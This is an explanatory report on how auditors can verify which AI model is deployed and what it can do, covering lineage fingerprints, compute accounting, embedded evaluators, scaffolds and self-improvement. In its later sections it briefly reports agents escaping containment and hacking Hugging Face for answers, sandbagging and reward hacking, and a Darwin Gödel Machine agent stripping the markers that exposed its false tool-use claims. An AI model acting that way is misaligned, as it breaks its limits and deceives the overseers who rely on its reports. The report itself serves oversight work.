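Copies also leave the developer's control. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes two cases from 2024. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner with early access. Later that year, a team released Llama3-V, which it had derived from another group's open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper credit. The team admitted this after public scrutiny and withdrew the model. A check of the original developer's own service would have shown nothing unusual in either case.

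### Recognising a copy after someone has changed it

A hash is of little help when an auditor finds a model of unknown origin that someone may have altered. The auditor needs a lineage fingerprint, which researchers compute from a model's weights, internal activity or answers.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, use internal activity, specifically attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the one it is processing. They write 60 pairs of prompts in which one word reverses the meaning, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, they proceed as follows:

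1. They run both prompts through the model and record its attention as a table of numbers for every attention unit in every layer.
2. They subtract the first prompt's table from the second's, which leaves only the shift in attention that the changed word caused.
3. They summarise each table of differences by its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns.

Stacking the results gives a matrix F with one row for each pair of prompts. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues work out how similar each row is to every other row within each model, and then ask whether the two models show the same pattern of similarities. The measure is called CKA:

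CKA(F, F′) = tr(K K′) / √[tr(K²) · tr(K′²)]

K is the table of similarities between the rows of F after subtracting the averages, K′ is the same for F′, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. If each row held a single number, CKA would equal the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if three pairs of prompts shift one model's attention by 1, 2 and 3 units, a second model with shifts of 2, 4 and 6 would score 1 against it, and a third with shifts of 1, 3 and 2 would score 0.25. Because CKA compares prompts with prompts, it works even if the two models have different numbers of layers.

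Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several older ones, mostly on descendants of Meta's Llama-2 7B. The table shows how similar each altered model is to an original model it derives from.

| Alteration | PCS (weights) | REEF (internal activity) | AttnDiff (internal activity) | LLMmap (answers) | ProFlingo (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.240 |
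| Further training on 13 billion tokens | 0.939 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.280 |
| Further training on 700 billion tokens | 0.505 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.900 | 0.140 |
| Merging its weights with other models' | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.765 | 0.300 |
| Merging its output behaviour into another model | 0.000 | 0.620 | 0.785 | 0.241 | 0.160 |
| Pruning from 7 billion to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.040 |

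The weight-based fingerprint works very well after light fine-tuning but fails after pruning, which deletes whole rows, units or layers, so the two sets of weights no longer line up. The fingerprints based on internal activity worked well in every case except the merger of output behaviour, in which a new model learned to reproduce the probabilities of several others. The new model contained none of this parent's weights, so it is debatable whether it counts as a copy.

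Each method has its own scale, so a score is hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models for comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 derivatives of Llama-2 7B and 33 unrelated models. With a cutoff of 0.25, AttnDiff recognised all 36 derivatives, but its reported precision of 82% implies that it also flagged eight of the unrelated models. With a cutoff of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight derivatives. The separation is less clean than in the paper's headline figures, which are above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. Over all cutoffs, AttnDiff had an AUC of 0.988, negligibly higher than REEF's 0.987. PCS had an AUC of 0.957, LLMmap 0.893 and ProFlingo 0.837.

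AttnDiff takes about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, but the checker must be able to read the model's internal activity. It therefore suits an evaluator working inside a company or a court that has seized the model file. Someone who can only query the model through an endpoint has to rely on its answers, which provide the weakest evidence. LLMmap, which sends eight specially written questions, recognised 30 of the 36 derivatives at a cutoff of 0.5 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 33 unrelated models.

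### Shared wrong answers

Li's comparison of wrong answers to obscure factual questions also needs only an endpoint. For two models, Li calculates

H = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions that both answer wrongly)

and leaves out questions that either model declined to answer. Correct answers are less useful, because any two good models share many of them.

Li applied this to 201 models and sorted pairs into three groups. If H is at least 0.30 and the models' factual knowledge largely overlaps, Li treats them as the same weights with different settings or light retraining. Values between 0.10 and 0.30 suggest that one model is a further-trained version of the other, that they share an ancestor, or that one was trained on the other's output. Below 0.10, with at least ten questions to compare, the pair looks no more alike than models from different companies.

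The results suggest that developers differ greatly in how often they replace or overhaul their base models. Successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 all scored below 0.10, which is consistent with OpenAI training a new base model, or greatly changing the old one, each time. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 scored 0.23, which is consistent with continued training of one base. The Chinese company Zhipu seems to alternate between the two patterns, with scores of 0.04 between GLM-4.5 and 4.6, 0.21 between 4.6 and 4.7, and 0.01 between 4.7 and 5. Nobody outside these companies can confirm these interpretations for closed models.

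An auditor should not rely heavily on the score for any single pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 scored 0.13, or two matching answers out of 15. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%, which includes all three of Li's groups. Cautious models make the problem worse because they decline many of the hard questions, leaving few wrong answers to compare.

Some matches between different companies' models are also hard to explain by copied weights. Among roughly 14,000 such pairs, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with GPT-4o, Llama-3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max, and it cannot have started from the weights of all four. Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text written by several other models. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.38 on 21 questions, which Li considers too few to rule out an innocent explanation. A high score therefore shows that two models share something,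 which may be their weights or only some of their training text.

Li's pairs are all released models, so they don't show how much H falls after a known amount of fine-tuning, or whether it stays high after merging and pruning. A useful experiment would be to run the questions on the Llama-2 7B descendants that Zhang and colleagues used, because the histories of those models are public.

### Why a complete check needs both kinds of fingerprint

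A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning cannot show that no fine-tuning took place. In experiments with Llama-2 7B, AttnDiff gave a similarity of 0.999 after 5 million tokens of extra training and 0.986 after 700 billion, 140,000 times as much. REEF's score was slightly higher after the longer training. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so another 700 billion would pass the European Commission's one-third threshold for a new model, yet both fingerprints would still match almost perfectly.

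Li's test has the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.1, which was trained further, agreed with its predecessor more often (89%) than GPT-5 Pro, which probably has the same weights as GPT-5, agreed with GPT-5 (56%). These two figures would not have shown which model's weights had changed.

An auditor therefore needs a change-detecting test as well as a lineage test, and has to read the two results together:

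| Change-detecting test | Lineage test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change found | Match | The declared version, or a change too small for the test |
| Change found | Match | The declared base, retrained, compressed or served differently |
| Change found | No match | A different base model |
| No change found | No match | An error in one of the tests |

In the second row, the provider has probably departed from a declared version, unless only the serving software changed, though the model may still fall within a declared class. The lineage match also helps the auditor decide what to do next, because a retrained model may need a new evaluation only of the abilities that changed, while a new base model needs a full evaluation.

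### Listing copies and accounting for computing power

Both kinds of fingerprint require a model to test, so an auditor still has to find the copies. The developer could provide an inventory of every machine that holds the weights, with the hash of the version on it and its purpose. The list would have to include cloud partners, backups and research clusters. An auditor could then inspect a random sample. If 20 of 1,000 listed servers ran something other than the listed version, inspecting 100 servers at random would find at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time. But an auditor cannot sample a machine that the developer left off the list, and nobody can list every copy of a model with public weights.

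Accounting for computing power would help auditors find undeclared machines, because a stored copy of the model does nothing until someone runs it on expensive chips. The developer would report how many chips it has and how much of their time went to serving customers, declared training, other research and sitting idle. An auditor could compare the total with purchase records and electricity use, and ask about any time unaccounted for.

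An account of each day's computing could reveal a secret new base model but not a modest retraining of an existing one. A training run of 3×10²⁵ operations would keep 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips busy for almost three months, too long to dismiss as a rounding error. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take the same chips about two and a half minutes. An account accurate to within 1% would leave up to 14 minutes a day unexplained, enough for five such fine-tunes.

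### Evaluators inside the laboratories

People who work on site can ask about gaps in an inventory and look at records that outside tests can't reach. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun work on these terms.

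The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article that quotes the terms. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

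METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified. A parameter count would probably fall under architecture, so METR might be able to say that a model was within its declared size but not what that size was.

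METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it made no redactions. The right to redact can still matter a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

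OpenAI took a more limited approach. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that each assessor's access depends on its task and can include model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

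The assessors' tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors during training, testing and internal use.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
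- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

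None of these tasks is to check that customers are getting the declared versions of the models. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use. The evaluators could therefore encounter the copies that endpoint tests miss, but they will be studying how those copies behave, not counting them or tracing what became of them. Anthropic's evaluators may have a wide enough remit to check deployed versions. Amodei's pledge, which Gyges (2026) quotes in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, gives embedded evaluators the role of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". That role would include checking deployed versions if Anthropic made a commitment about them, but the pledge does not mention such checks.

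Gyges doubts METR could enforce such a commitment. The team is small, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. These objections matter most if METR finds something Anthropic does not want to correct. Regulators and customers would still learn about the problem from a public report, which they often cannot do from outside tests.

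Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to add the missing task by having developers make specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. A developer could claim, for example, that every server answering to a given public name loads weights with a given hash, and that it has listed every further-trained copy. Evaluators on site could compare the first claim with deployment records and the second with training logs. They would need to repeat the work after each update, which a six-week or four-month visit does not allow, and they could not see a copy that had already left the company.

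## Does an unchanged model mean unchanged capability?

A deployed system may be able to do things it could not do during its evaluation, even if an auditor has confirmed that the provider's servers load exactly the declared weights and on-site evaluators have found no undeclared copies. Auditors check size and weights mainly to limit capability or to keep an old evaluation valid, and the checks achieve this only to the extent that capability depends on size and weights.

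Critics of size limits point out that developers keep getting more capability out of a given number of parameters, so a replacement model can stay within the limit and be far stronger. They object to fixed weights because engineers also keep getting more capability out of the same weights, by building better software around them or letting the model compute for longer. Defenders reply that fixed weights at least give evaluators a model they can test again.

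### More capability from the same number of parameters

A group at Tsinghua University proposed a measure called capability density in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). The group estimates how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, and divides this by the number the model actually has:

ρ = N_ref / N

A model with 10 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 40 billion has a density of 4. The group then fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

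ln ρ_max = At + B

Here t is the release date, and A and B are constants. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group found from 29 open base models that density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, density rises about twelvefold in a year. After a year, a provider limited to 70 billion parameters could replace its model with one that performs like an older model with 870 billion parameters.

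The rate is much less certain than the direction. The Tsinghua group relies on benchmarks and accepts that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately, so a density is relative to the chosen tests and reference model. The line also follows the best models, not typical ones. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That is a tenfold gain in three years, whereas the law would give more than a thousandfold. But even at the slower rate, the capability that a size limit permits would double about every 11 months.

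### Reasoning compresses, but stored facts do not

Li tested whether newer models also store more facts per parameter. Using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li fitted the share of obscure factual questions that each answered correctly:

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀N + β₂m

Here N is the number of parameters in billions and m is the release date in months. The estimate of β₁ was 0.149, so doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points to accuracy. If 3.5 months of progress raised accuracy as much as doubling the size, as the Densing Law suggests, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by 0.0129 a month, or 15.4 points a year. Li's estimate of β₂ was only 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Even the top of that interval is equivalent to making a model 1.8 times as large each year, compared with about 11 times under the Densing Law.

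Li then ran the same kind of analysis on scores that developers had published for standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Number of models | Monthly gain at a fixed size | Variation explained by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points | 52% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points | 69% |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points | 71% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points | 90% |

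Li's explanation is that parameters store facts, carry out procedures such as reasoning, and handle language. Better training can fit the same reasoning skill into fewer parameters because one method solves many problems, but each obscure fact still takes up its own space.

The contrast is probably real, although the benchmark figures may exaggerate it. Developers can train their models on questions similar to those in GPQA, which would raise scores more than general ability. The SimpleQA result rests on only ten models. Li's own factual questions are better evidence because Li tested every model on them in the same way.

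On these trends, replacing a 33-billion-parameter model with a new one of the same size a year later would raise its GPQA Diamond score by about 24 points and its score on Li's questions by less than two. An auditor who estimates size from a test of factual knowledge would correctly report that the model had not grown, but would be wrong to infer that it was no more capable. Conversely, a large gain on a reasoning test is weak evidence of extra parameters.

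### The same weights in a better scaffold

Fixing the weights rules out that kind of replacement, but the scaffold can still change. Some of the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the organisation ARC Prize. A model must play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, working out the rules and the goal as it plays. Humans can solve all the games.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model at 100%.

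ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail about the previous version. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran the same model on both, with six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

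| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points. But the scaffold mattered more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the adapted setup with no extra reasoning beat the standard setup at maximum effort by 34 points.

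On the standard setup, the run at maximum reasoning effort also cost less than the run at low effort ($26,098 versus $38,166), probably because a model that thinks longer about each move wastes fewer moves. A cap on spending per task would therefore not reliably limit what the model could do.

Other models show similar gains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing context affected GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that the model had scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The makers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents say their software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, though they have an interest in promoting it.

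Checks on size or weights would have missed these improvements, as they would miss any better scaffold. A test that sends a single short prompt and reads one token would also miss them, because there is no earlier reasoning to keep. The provider may not know about them either, since a customer can switch on the settings or write the scaffold.

ARC-AGI-3 probably overstates how much a scaffold usually adds. A model that forgets its reasoning after each move is at an unusual disadvantage in a long game, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised the score of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash by 27 points. That is still more than models of a fixed size typically gain in a year on GPQA Diamond, and it required no training.

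### Models that update their own weights

Capability can also grow when an AI system does some of the work of improving itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. For an auditor, the answer depends on whether the change is to the deployed weights, the software around them, or the next model.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates a model's weights. When the model reads a new passage, it writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. The system then fine-tunes the model on this "self-edit" using LoRA. The model learns to write better self-edits through reinforcement learning. It writes several, and the system applies each one, tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage, and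 rewards the self-edits that lead to better answers.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. The original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly when it could not see the passage. Fine-tuning it on material it had written raised this to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after. Fine-tuning it on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. However, as the model learned more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

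Self-editing is the easiest form of self-improvement to detect from inside the provider's machines, because a hash would reveal every edit. An auditor working from outside would need a test sensitive enough to detect LoRA updates.

If a provider kept separate updates for each customer, a single hash could not describe the service. The provider could instead declare the hash of the starting weights and the procedure that updates them. An auditor could then check whether a given update followed from that procedure, but would not know in advance what the updated model could do.

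### Agents that rewrite their own code or memory

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, leaves the weights alone. It starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that lets it read and edit files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that performed well or have few descendants.
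2. That agent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own program.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and, if it still works, adds it to the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and started generating several solutions and choosing among them. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment, did not change.

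A more recent agent did something similar within a single task. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox where it could write and run code while playing. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program for finding paths, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. On longer runs, it built small software libraries for particular games.

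Checks on weights cannot detect any of this. If the provider runs the agent, it could declare a hash of the agent's program, and secure hardware could attest to it. But a program that edits itself is supposed to change, and an agent's memory changes every time it learns something. The hash would therefore keep changing, and an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the agent had saved a note about a user's preferences or gained a major new skill. An auditor could learn more from a log of every edit. If the agent runs on a customer's machine, the provider can't supply the hash or the log, and the remaining option is to test what the whole agent can do.

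### Models that help to build their successors

A developer can also use a deployed model, without changing its weights, to write code, run experiments and prepare data for its successor. The successor will have a new hash, but neither that hash nor the successor's answers show how much of the work a model did.

METR studied this process inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and use of AI.

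METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave a lower figure of 1.4. METR says this lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

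METR's estimate of AI's contribution is even more tentative. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the coming year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that simple extrapolation would lead within a year to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the building of better ones. That extrapolation is at least as uncertain as METR's figures, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

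The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it is to turn such a measurement into a rule. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a higher overall figure described as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

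METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what its current models had shown.

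The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so even evaluators who spent eleven weeks inside the company could not have determined whether the acceleration was above or below two. Technical checks also cannot confirm an expectation about future models. Evaluators can only ask what the expectation is based on and whether the company acts consistently with it.

The table summarises which checks could reveal each kind of self-improvement.

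| Check | Model updates its own weights | Agent rewrites its code or memory | Model helps to build its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size estimate | No | No | Only if the successor is released and much larger |
| Output test of the bare model | If the changes are large enough | No | Only once the successor replaces it |
| Hash or attestation of the weights | Yes, at every update | No | Only once the successor replaces it |
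| Capability test of the whole system | If the tested skills improve | If the tested skills improve | Only by testing the successor |
| Evaluators with internal records | Yes | If the developer runs the agent | Yes, but with wide uncertainty |

### A ban defined by capability

Lawmakers can avoid the problem of fixing size or weights by regulating what a system can do. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban of this kind, which would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI, along with a pause in advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

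Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence. The first covers a system that equals or surpasses human thinking across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

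The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary contains neither that term nor such a list. It says a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that includes systems with such abilities in the ban itself. The sponsors had not yet released the bill's full text when they announced it on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

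An evaluator could not apply any of these definitions using a size estimate or a hash, but could apply parts of them using capability tests. For example, the evaluator could put a model in a sandbox, order it to shut down and record whether it complied. This might show that the model had subverted the command, but a model that complied in a hundred trials might still resist in an untested situation. Real incidents would also be evidence. Axios describes one in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

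Particular tests can compare a model with humans. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but ARC Prize says the result does not make it an artificial general intelligence. To apply the bill's definition, a regulator would need to decide how many domains make a "broad range" and which people to compare the system with.

The words "can easily be modified" are harder to apply because they concern systems that do not exist yet. An evaluator would have to try different scaffolds and fine-tunes and judge which were easy. GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7% to 99.9% after a change in setup that most people would call easy. Failing to find an easy modification would not show that none existed. This uncertainty would matter a great deal to developers, since individuals could face up to 20 years in prison under the bill.

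### What fixed weights still guarantee

Defenders of weight checks can accept all of this and still argue that an unchanged model makes the problem smaller. Let S(w, s) be the score of a system with weights w and setup s, where the setup includes the scaffold and the amount of computation per answer. The highest score that anyone could get from those weights is

C(w) = max over s of S(w, s)

An evaluator who tries only one setup learns that the ceiling, C(w), is at least as high as the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted setup. Its ceiling was the same in both tests, but the second result raised the known lower bound.

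If the weights stay fixed, evaluators can build on earlier results. They can try a new scaffold on the model they certified last year and know that any difference comes from the scaffold. If the provider also changes the weights, the difference could come from either change or both. The Next Web admits that its coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different setups. On the standard setup, the newer model's advantage was 55 points. The other 37 points came from changing the setup while keeping the model the same.

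The argument holds only if there is a limit on what a scaffold may contain. If the scaffold can call a second, stronger model, the system's ceiling no longer depends only on w. Search engines and databases pose a milder version of the same problem, because they supply facts that the weights do not hold. An agent that keeps rewriting its own program could also keep finding better setups for a long time, so a fixed ceiling may offer little reassurance if it is far above anything evaluators have measured.

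Even so, if the weights are unchanged, the developer cannot have trained the model on dangerous new material or removed its safeguards by fine-tuning. And if the model later does something unexpected, investigators can reproduce the conditions and study the system that did it, provided someone has kept the weights. The developer of a closed model therefore has to keep every declared version after retiring it, or deposit a copy with a trusted body.

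### Repeating capability tests

Periodic retests of the system's capabilities complement a weight check. Retests triggered only by training compute would miss a new scaffold, which requires no training. An evaluator also needs to retest on a regular schedule and whenever a much better scaffold appears.

Each round should include two runs. One repeats the original test with the original setup, so that any change in the score points to the model or the way the provider serves it. The other uses the best setup available, to find out what a capable customer could now do. ARC Prize will similarly report results from both its standard setup and setups adapted to particular providers.

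Such tests cost far more than checking a model's identity. ARC Prize's best standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 and its best adapted run about $19,000. Repeating both every month would cost about $540,000 a year for a single benchmark. The border-input test, which can detect a single step of fine-tuning, costs about $2 a year per endpoint, so it makes sense to run it constantly and save the expensive tests for a detected change, a new scaffold or a scheduled review.

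Capability tests are also less sensitive to small changes. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model answers 70% of them correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The difference between two independent runs would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant at the 5% level. At Li's rate of 2 points a month, successive models of the same size would take more than four months to differ by that much. Comparing the answers question by question, or asking each question many times, would reduce the error, so a difference could be detected sooner.

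A model that already scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 cannot show further improvement on that test. A comment wunan shared on the forum LessWrong says an Anthropic system card described all of its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Evaluators have to replace such tests with harder ones. They should also run the new tests on the old model to get a baseline, which is possible only if the old weights still exist.

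Finally, a test can more easily show that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. Mowshowitz warns of sandbagging (performing below real ability) and reward hacking (pursuing a high grade instead of the intended task) by GPT-6.2 Astra. Reward hacking occurred in one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers asked it to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed the false claims.

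Evaluators can look for hidden ability by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the kind of task they suspect it of failing on purpose. If the score jumps after very little training, the original model probably had much of the ability already. But the fine-tuned copy has different weights from the declared version, so the evaluators must judge how much of the improvement came from existing ability and how much from the new training.
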